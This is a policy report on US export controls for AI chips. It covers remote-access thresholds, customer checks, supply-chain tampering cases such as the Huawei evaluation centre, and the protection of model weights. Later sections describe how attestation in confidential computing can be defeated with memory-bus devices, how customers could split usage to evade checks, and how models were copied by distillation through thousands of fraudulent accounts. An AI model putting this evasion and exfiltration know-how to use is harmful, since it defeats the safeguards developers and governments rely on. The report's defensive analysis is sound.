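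| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 758 | about 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 573 | about 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 | about 42 |

These values are consistent with an earlier Bureau of Industry and Security rule from January 2026, which gives the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips with a TPP below 21,000. A customer using the larger format of 72 chips per rack would pass the threshold with its fifth rack of B200s.

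A Chinese developer using 758 H100s, just within the limit, could repeat one of the best-known training runs of 2024 in about five months, though not the experiments that led up to it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training the Chinese company DeepSeek's model took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, an export version of the H100 with the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. On 758 chips, that would take about 3,700 hours. The largest models of 2026 would take years to train on the same chips.

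The threshold measures computing speed, not total use, so renting 700 H100s for three years stays below it, while renting 800 for a month seems to exceed it. How to count multiple customers is also not entirely clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes access for "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies" in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, a cautious operator will add them together and apply for a licence.

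#### Linked data centres

Computing power at several sites counts together if a network links the data centres so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Without this provision, a customer could rent 500 H100s (a TPP of 7.9 million) at each of two sites and use them together while staying below the threshold at each. The provision does not obviously stop a customer from renting 500 chips from each of three unconnected companies. Those chips would be awkward to use for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but they would work well for inference or many small experiments.

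#### Changes of use, and services that already exist

If a data centre imports chips for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, it then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. US export law counts a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country, as well as a change in who holds it. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply for the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. This may be the most important part of the rule for a local partner, because it makes the partner answerable to the US government for its customers as long as it has the chips.

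Data centres that were providing this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignores the deadline might keep its current chips running but would have trouble buying the next generation.

#### Licensing policy and the exception for recommender systems

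BIS will decide applications case by case, which is milder than its policy on sales. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS presumes that it will refuse exports of advanced chips to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if they operate elsewhere. A Chinese company that wants H100-class computing in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of a licence if a Malaysian firm owns the chips and rents them out. Yet the same rule allows case-by-case review, on certain conditions, for exports of chips such as the H200 from the United States to China itself.

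No licence is necessary for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. However, a recommender system can run on the same chips as a large language model, and a customer could switch from one to the other with a software update. The exception therefore depends on the operator knowing what its customer is running.

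#### Five countries with their own licence requirement

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The rule also restores an older licence requirement for another group of countries, which includes Qatar.

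Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files certain reports. The rule on remote access still applies to them, so an American operator in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. A data centre inside the United States seems to fall outside that rule, because chips installed there are never exported.

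BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion. A host government that wants its national AI company to keep receiving chips now has a reason to watch the country's other data centres.

### Objections to the rule

Some of the sharpest objections concern earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster, which advises technology companies, writes that BIS has made "significant but contestable assertions" about them. Their operators could argue that the government's advice of 2009 and 2014 allowed what they did. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. That is a good reason to change the policy, but it does little to justify punishing anyone who relied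 on the earlier advice.

Morrison Foerster also expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. A company with many sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from all the others, which is expensive and leaves some machines idle. Without a provision for adding up linked sites, however, customers would divide their orders to stay under the threshold. BIS could remove part of the cost with a clearer definition, without weakening the rule.

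BIS has also drawn a complaint about procedure because it issued an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this type of rule for emergencies. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but most of the 90 days for existing services will have passed by then. However, advance notice would have given buyers time to stock up.

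The commercial objection is that Chinese customers will switch to non-American suppliers, and that data centres in places like Malaysia will buy fewer US chips. Supporters think the restrictions are worth the lost sales. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS has left room for trade by reviewing applications individually and exempting recommender systems. How much trade survives will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and licensing had barely begun by early December.

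For host countries, the exemption for American companies may matter most. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import after some paperwork. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because the US government can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. But it pushes host countries towards depending on US operators, which many of these countries started national AI companies to avoid.

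### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a data-centre company based in Singapore. The Associated Press reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Johnson refers to reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Megaspeed faces two kinds of public accusation. Associated Press describes a suspicion that the company diverted Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a suspicion that it sold remote access to Chinese companies. Diversion would have been illegal, but remote access might well have been lawful before 19 November 2026, given BIS's old advice. BIS now views such arrangements less favorably.

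Neither suspicion had led to a published finding by mid-November. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was investigating whether anyone had re-exported chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe chips had been diverted.

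To check this customer, the supplier would first have had to establish where Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered, which a registered address in Singapore doesn't show. Associated Press calls the company Singapore-based, but Johnson calls it Chinese. Under the headquarters test, Megaspeed would have needed a licence for every advanced chip since November 2023 if its parent was in China, but would usually have needed none if its parent was in Singapore.

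Even the right answer would not have shown Nvidia who was renting the chips. To find that out, it needed Megaspeed's customer list, the owners of each customer and the number of chips each customer used. To rule out diversion, it needed the serial numbers of everything it had sold and a way to match them with the machines in the racks. A visit to a few sites can show that a real cloud business exists there, but it can't account for $12 billion of equipment.

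Governments may also have reasons not to act on what they know. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, better customer checks would not have led to earlier restrictions.

Downing reports that Nvidia has since set a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners. If the quota counts chips, a data centre with 10,000 B200s could comply while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, which is almost fifteen times the government's threshold.

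### What the checks can catch

In an **end-use check**, an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as the licence requires. The visit can expose a shell company with no data centre or a warehouse full of unopened boxes, but it shows only what was there that day. The official usually needs the host government's consent, which gives the partner some warning, and cannot tell by looking at a server who is logged in to it.

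Location verification could replace some of those visits. The chip holds a secret key, and a trusted server sends it a message that only that chip can answer correctly, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the answer takes. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds, and delaying its answer would only make it appear farther away.

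The method is too coarse to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, and a slow response may just mean a congested network. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also respond from another machine. A chip that doesn't respond may have been moved to China, or it may be broken or in storage, so an inspector still has to check in person. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing software to show operators where their chips are, but the software would be optional, so a smuggler would not use it. Proposals in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips, according to Associated Press.

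None of this helps when the chips stay where they are and a barred company rents them. Detecting that requires customer identification, in which the operator collects each customer's registration papers, traces its ultimate parent and confirms who is paying. These checks catch a Chinese company that rents in its own name or through a subsidiary it hasn't hidden. They are much weaker against a front company with a local director and a foreign bank account, and weaker still when the customer is a reseller, because the operator doesn't know who the reseller's customers are. The rule covers indirect access, so a careful operator would require resellers to disclose their customers' names and would refuse to supply resellers that don't.

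Usage monitoring can show that a customer isn't what it claims to be. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a customer at the threshold, with 95 servers, uses up to about a megawatt. That would be hard to notice in the total electricity use of a 100-megawatt data centre, but meters on individual racks would show it. Operators can also look at the pattern of use, because training keeps hundreds of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a public service is usually busier during the day than at night. An operator should question a small software company in Jakarta that suddenly uses a megawatt around the clock.

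Monitoring of this kind reveals how much a customer is computing, and sometimes what sort of work it is, but not for whom. A customer can also spread its work over several accounts, or mix training with other jobs to make it harder to recognize. The operator could learn more by reading the customer's programs and data, but most customers would object, and confidential computing is designed to prevent it. A reviewer who requires confidential computing to protect an American developer's model weights may therefore also make it harder for the operator to notice that what another tenant calls a recommender system is actually a language model.

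## Tampering through equipment, software and maintenance

A local partner that turns away every barred customer can still change how the system behaves. In a national deployment, the partner's staff often order the network switches, replace failed parts and install updates. Because their job is to alter equipment, a harmful change can pass for routine maintenance.

### What a partner can change in the course of its work

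An export licence covers the AI chips, but a data centre also needs switches, power supplies and cooling equipment. The partner may buy these from any supplier unless its contract forbids it. Modern power and cooling equipment contains small computers that take commands over a network. Whoever controls these computers can shut down the AI servers, which are densely packed and soon overheat without cooling.

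Repairs give a technician physical access to the inside of a server. The replacement part may not be the one the maker shipped, and a disk the technician takes away may still hold data.

Partners also install firmware, the software stored inside a component. Much of it starts before the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it. Ordinary security programs can inspect little of it. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or replace its software remotely.

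An update can change thousands of machines at once. Someone with an administrator account can turn off protections, create other accounts and, on many systems, delete the record of these actions.

In advice to telecoms operators, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2020), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, listed functions in which it thought nobody could manage the risk from "high risk vendors". They include administration and login systems, network monitoring, virtualisation (software that divides a machine among several users) and orchestration (software that decides which machine does what). Elsewhere in 5G and full-fibre networks, such a vendor could supply up to 35 percent of each type of equipment. The operator of an AI data centre usually runs all four functions, so a reviewer who followed the British advice might let a distrusted partner supply some hardware but not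 operate the site.

### Sabotage, intrusion and poor engineering

In **deliberate sabotage**, the partner or one of its employees makes a harmful change. In a **third-party compromise**, an outsider breaks into the partner and uses its access. Hackers did this to SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, by adding malicious code to its updates while the company was building them. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates in 2020, which carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature. **Poor engineering** leaves an unintended flaw that anyone who finds it can exploit.

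Replacing a hostile partner with a friendly one reduces the danger of sabotage but may not reduce the danger of intrusion. A friendly partner with careless security could be worse than a distrusted one with good security. National AI sites are attractive targets. *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites Iranian intrusions into the Emirati oil and gas industries in 2024. It predicts that Russian intelligence will take an interest in the planned US-Emirati AI campus because a break-in there would embarrass Washington.

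It is often impossible to tell which of the three produced a flaw, since a competent saboteur would make it look like a mistake. This matters if a government intends to act only on proof of intent. The UK's Cabinet Office once said it could respond to an attack through Chinese equipment by pressing phone companies to end their contracts, but would need "firm evidence of Chinese attribution". Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), called this option "feeble at best". But a reviewer can't treat every flaw as sabotage either. GCHQ told the committee that researchers frequently find flaws in every vendor's equipment.

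### The Huawei evaluation centre

The UK has made the fullest public attempt to control these risks by inspection. BT, its largest telecoms company, signed a contract in 2005 to buy routers and other equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Officials had known of Huawei's interest in the contract since 2003 but did not tell ministers about the security concerns until 2006. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

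Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. Huawei gave them equipment and source code, the human-readable text of its programs. They examined both single products and whole networks, and aimed to cover every relevant product at least once every two years. They normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the details, as they did in 2019.

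Inspection was only one of four safeguards. Phone companies also designed their networks to limit what Huawei's equipment could reach, the government encouraged the companies to put security terms in their contracts, and GCHQ did its own technical work.

In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself because it employed the staff of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ them instead. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could see the company's internal database of defects and had more influence on its engineers than outsiders would. The committee answered that better engineering gives no extra protection against deliberate flaws. The National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre's independence in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The staff remained Huawei employees,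 but from early 2014 an oversight board of officials, phone companies and Huawei executives supervised their work.

### What the oversight board found

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) said the board could offer "only limited assurance".

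The main reason for the change was a problem with the code. Reading source code protects a network only if the equipment runs that code. A build process turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device executes. The centre wanted to build each product itself and check that its binary was equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei didn't promise the full code until December 2016. The board's inspectors had therefore been reading incomplete code when it declared the risks sufficiently mitigated.

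Having all the code didn't solve the problem. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes outdated tools, some of which could produce different binaries from the same source, and build machines that still contained leftovers from earlier work. Components with the same version number had different contents. One product passed the test, but no UK phone company could use that version because it didn't work with the rest of their equipment.

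The code was also poor. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library that often handles data from untrusted sources, so manufacturers need to keep it up to date. One version of Huawei's 4G base-station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The inspectors also found that a function called "SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy" copied memory in an unsafe way, although anyone reading the main program would have thought it followed Huawei's coding rules. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

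| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds that matched the source | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 of 4 pilot products | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Still 1 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Specific flaws fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line access equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that turned off other protections. The centre also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station because Huawei supplied different versions to the UK's four mobile operators.

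The board called the centre's staff world-class and took their discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the 2019 flaws in the UK. But the inspectors could describe only the products they had examined, and they couldn't vouch for the next version while Huawei's engineering kept producing new flaws. Even limited assurance was possible only because the UK knew the defects in its existing equipment so well.

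The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, although this did not harm its work. A contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns, but its audits did not cover the quality of the technical work.

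### Why the UK excluded Huawei in 2020

In January 2020 the UK planned to keep Huawei in the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, under the 35 percent cap. In May the United States tightened its export rules to stop manufacturers from using US technology to make Huawei-designed chips. The NCSC expected Huawei either to fit other companies' chips into old designs, which is risky, or to build new products with untested tools. The centre would have had to examine those tools as well, and the NCSC doubted that it could hire enough people.

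Sending designs and binaries to the centre might also have broken US law, because the centre belonged to Huawei's UK company, which was on the US Entity List. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

In July 2020, the NCSC advised against using 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions. The government went further and told phone companies not to buy any new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year, as the MP Gillian Keegan explained on her website.

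The inspectors' findings contributed to this decision because Huawei's record gave the NCSC little confidence that the company could redesign its products safely. But nobody announced finding a deliberate back door, and without the sanctions the January policy might well have continued. Inspections also could not address some of the NCSC's reasons for considering Huawei high-risk, including its large market share, China's cyber attacks on the UK, and a 2017 Chinese law under which the state could order the company to act against British interests.

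The NCSC also advised against quickly removing all existing Huawei equipment, because replacing so much of the national network at once would be more dangerous than keeping it. It wanted to allow new Huawei fibre equipment for a transitional period, since there was only one other major supplier. A country that comes to distrust its AI partner after the data centre is running could also have to choose between keeping the partner's equipment and taking the risks of replacing it quickly.

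### Microsoft's digital escorts

Inspecting equipment doesn't show who will log in to it later. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department had citizenship requirements for people who handled sensitive data, so Microsoft assigned US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, to supervise the engineers.

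Many escorts lacked the skill to judge the work, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. Such an escort can confirm that an engineer ran a program called "repair" but cannot tell whether the program did anything else. ProPublica's reports describe an opportunity for espionage and sabotage, not a known attack.

The arrangement lasted for about a decade without Pentagon officials noticing, according to ProPublica. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice to the government. But the security plan for the department, which ProPublica obtained, mentions neither foreign engineers nor Microsoft's operations in China. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved it without knowing that foreign engineers were involved.

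Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department after the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access" its systems, ProPublica reported. The rules that followed in September 2025 seem narrower. They ban personnel based in China. According to ProPublica, they also require companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, which implies that engineers in other countries may continue to do this work. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts, but confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in another of its government clouds.

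At a national AI data centre, American staff might escort local technicians, or local staff might escort the supplier's engineers. Either way, the escort needs to be about as skilled as the person doing the work. A record of each session helps investigators but doesn't prevent harm. It would be safer for a second qualified engineer to read each change and try it on a test machine before anyone installs it.

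### What the standard checks can prove

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, gives the name, version and supplier of each piece of software in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, the owner can search the list to see which machines need a patch. But the list records only what the supplier believes or claims is in the product, and it can be misleading. In Huawei's base station, for example, components with the same version number differed, and developers had copied fragments of OpenSSL throughout the code. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file helps detect such differences, because changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Even then, the owner can't tell from the list whether the supplier left out a component or whether the listed ones are any good.

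A build is **reproducible** if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same binary. If an independent team's binary matches the supplier's, nobody has inserted code between the source and the finished product, unless the tools themselves are compromised. Comparing builds could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers altered the code during the build. It would not expose a flaw in the source code, because both binaries would contain it. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Someone also has to confirm that the installed machine is running the matching binary. A match also can't rule out hidden behaviour in an AI model, because that behaviour comes from the model's weights rather than readable code.

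A separate management network keeps the controls for servers, power and cooling away from customers and the internet. An inspector can test this by trying to reach the controls from a customer's machine, though a failed attempt only shows that the separation worked that day. Separation is a good defence against outsiders. The HCSEC Oversight Board credited the design of British networks with making Huawei's flaws harder to exploit. Separation protects much less against the partner's own administrators, who have legitimate access to the management network.

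The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on supply-chain risk, Special Publication 800-161, which it last revised substantially in 2022. It advises organisations to identify their critical suppliers, assess them, put security requirements in contracts and plan for a supplier's failure. It divides this work between senior management, programme managers and the people who run individual systems. A partner that follows the guidance can show a reviewer how it checks replacement parts and who approves its purchases. But the guidance covers how to manage an organisation, not how to test a product, and NIST doesn't certify companies against it. Staff may also fail to follow written procedures. Huawei had required its developers to follow a secure coding standard since 2013, but in 2018 the centre found extensive violations of it.

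### Whether inspection can replace trust in the supplier

Inspection is useful because buyers often trust equipment on less evidence than an inspection would provide. The Cabinet Office said the UK's Huawei evaluation centre aimed to reduce the risk of Huawei equipment to about that of established manufacturers, including American ones. By 2019 the UK knew a great deal about the flaws in Huawei's products, while a buyer who accepts a switch from a friendly country without examining it may not know about its flaws.

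The most common objection is that there is too much code. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that telecoms equipment contained over a million lines, and that it was "just impossible" to be sure of finding everything. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need about 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, to read a million lines once. The centre relied heavily on automated tools for this reason. AI models can now read code much faster than people, which weakens the objection.

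Reading code faster doesn't help if the code changes after the inspection. The centre aimed to examine each product every two years, but some of Huawei's patches altered a large part of a product at once. Inspectors also need the supplier to hand over its source code. Huawei had a strong reason to agree, because approval in Britain could help it win customers elsewhere. A small country buying scarce American chips has less to offer in return, and may find it hard to get the same access to its supplier's firmware.

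Inspection is best at finding poor engineering, and it can also find many of the weaknesses that an intruder would use. It is least useful against deliberate sabotage by someone who can change the system afterwards, so how far it can replace trust depends on how much access the partner keeps. If a firm delivers a cooling unit and never connects to it again, a thorough inspection at delivery covers most of what that firm could do. A data-centre operator, however, installs firmware and holds administrator accounts for as long as the site runs, so the reviewer also has to consider what the operator's staff can change without anyone else's approval.

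## Theft, copying and alteration of models

A data centre's staff may also be able to copy or alter the AI model on its servers. An inspector can notice that a chip is missing from a rack, but copying the model's weights leaves no such gap because the original files stay in place.

### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A stolen model costs far less to run than it did to train. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its study of how to protect model weights. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND puts the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

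The developer can't switch off a copy of a model on someone else's machine or see how people use it. An exporter that loses a shipment of chips can at least withhold spare parts and the next shipment, but model files need no spare parts, and whoever holds them can make more copies.

Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, so a thief gains most from the newest ones. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous even after better ones are released.

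The two best-known model leaks both began with people the developer had given the files to. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. A local partner that runs a developer's model on its own machines has much the same access to the files as that customer had.

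### What physical custody changes

If an American model's weights stay in the United States, a local partner abroad handles only the queries and the answers. It would have to break into the developer's network to steal the model. If the weights are on the partner's servers, its technicians can open the machines, attach devices and remove disks.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, hidden devices and armed break-ins. Many are ways to get access that an operator's staff have from their first day. RAND's analysis of state attacks mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that protection is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services carry out such operations on their own soil. A partner's home government may be able to send officers into the facility openly.

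One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines. Answers to users need little bandwidth. At about six bytes a word, a service that writes 100,000 words a second sends out only 0.6 megabytes a second. If the hardware caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte set of weights takes more than 11 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are effective and how much they would hamper legitimate users. The limits also don't stop a technician from walking out with a disk, so the files on the disk have to be encrypted too.

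### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments often use a scale from RAND's report to describe how well weights are protected. Each higher security level (SL) corresponds to a more capable group of attackers and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
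| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors; four independent layers |
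| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND doesn't offer the levels as a compliance standard, so a contract that promises "SL4" is vague unless it also lists the security measures.

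A less secure extra copy is one of the 38 attack vectors. A developer that protects its weights to SL4 at home but installs them at a partner's SL2 site therefore has only SL2 protection for that model. SL2 also isn't meant to stop insiders, who include the partner's own employees. A site that holds valuable weights needs at least SL3 to protect them from its own staff, and SL4 or SL5 if the partner's government might help those staff.

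### The level that developers have reached

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) still treats it as a goal for 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to stop an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

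No leading developer seems to publish its RAND security level. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". The developers' policies give some indication. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a security standard for its strongest model that was meant mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not cover sophisticated insiders. That standard is probably around SL2 or SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 as an example of a goal that one company can't reach alone.

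The draft SL5 standard would be hard to meet at a foreign partner's site. The weights would have to sit on a network with no outside connections, inside specially built rooms, and only people with the highest level of vetting could enter without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet even its own staff well enough without government help. A US developer would presumably find it harder still to vet technicians employed by another company in another country.

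However, the draft is mainly about laboratories that use AI to do AI research, and a ministry's chatbot has to be reachable from outside. Brookings similarly considers the overseas risks greatest at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research, and says the severity also depends on whether a US or a foreign cloud company operates the site. When BIS was tightening controls in January 2025, it still accepted that US developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A developer could host an older or smaller model at the partner's site and keep its best one at home.

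### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer run its model on a machine that it doesn't trust the owner of. The details vary between manufacturers, but the usual sequence is this:

1. **Delivery.** The developer sends the weights to the site in encrypted form. The operator can copy these files but can't use them.
2. **Encrypted memory.** The server's main processor creates a protected area for the model. It encrypts whatever it writes from this area to the memory chips, with a key that never leaves the processor. The operator's administrators control the rest of the machine but can't read this area.
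3. **Remote attestation.** The processor and the AI chip calculate a fingerprint of the software and settings they are running. They sign it with secret keys that the manufacturer's own certificates vouch for, and send the result to the developer.
4. **Checking.** The developer's server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
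5. **Key release.** If both are correct, the developer's server sends the key to the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The model can now run.

If the operator installs a modified program that saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the key doesn't arrive. The developer can also withhold future keys, for instance after a breach of contract, which gives it the kind of remote shut-off that host countries fear.

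The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 RAND did not think it was ready for production. The 2026 draft describes remaining gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection and code checking depend partly on the server's main processor, so a weakness there can also expose the AI chip. An attacker may also be able to get data out through approved programs by combining several permitted operations.

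### What physical access does to the guarantees

In autumn 2025, three academic teams showed that someone who can open the server may be able to defeat this protection by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, by researchers in Belgium and Britain, used a device that cost about $50 to access protected data on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. WireTap, by a US team, demonstrated a similar attack on Intel processors.

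TEE.fail, published that October, showed that the problem also affects servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers recovered secret keys from the processor, including attestation keys, and showed that this could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

The attestation keys matter most here, because someone who has one can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The developer's server would then accept the machine's signature and send it the decryption key for the weights. A thief might need to do this on only one machine, since every server in the building may run the same model.

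Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that manufacturers' commercial threat models exclude such attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mostly worries about hackers or a dishonest administrator working remotely, but it means the threat models don't cover a foreign partner that owns the building.

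Confidential computing still helps against such a partner because it stops administrators from copying the weights with a few commands. Stealing them then takes skilled people, special equipment and time alone with an open server. Cameras, locked cages and server seals can make that time hard to get, as long as the partner doesn't control them. But a reviewer shouldn't accept attestation alone as proof that the operator can't read the weights.

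### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy much of what a model does without having its weights. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI developers call this **distillation**. They use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but most leading companies' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

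In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Google reported the same month that it had detected an attempt to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models using more than 100,000 prompts.

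The cost is low compared with training a frontier model from scratch. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $240,000. The copier still has to pay for its own training, and the imitation may be weaker on anything the questions didn't cover. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much these companies gained. Anthropic competes with them and wanted tighter export controls, and 150,000 exchanges is small for a developer of DeepSeek's size.

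Querying a model can reveal some of its actual weights, but so far not all of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI then changed its service to make this harder.

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many queries a customer can send with one login. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which could look like normal use. Anthropic said the companies gained access through services that resell access to its models, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

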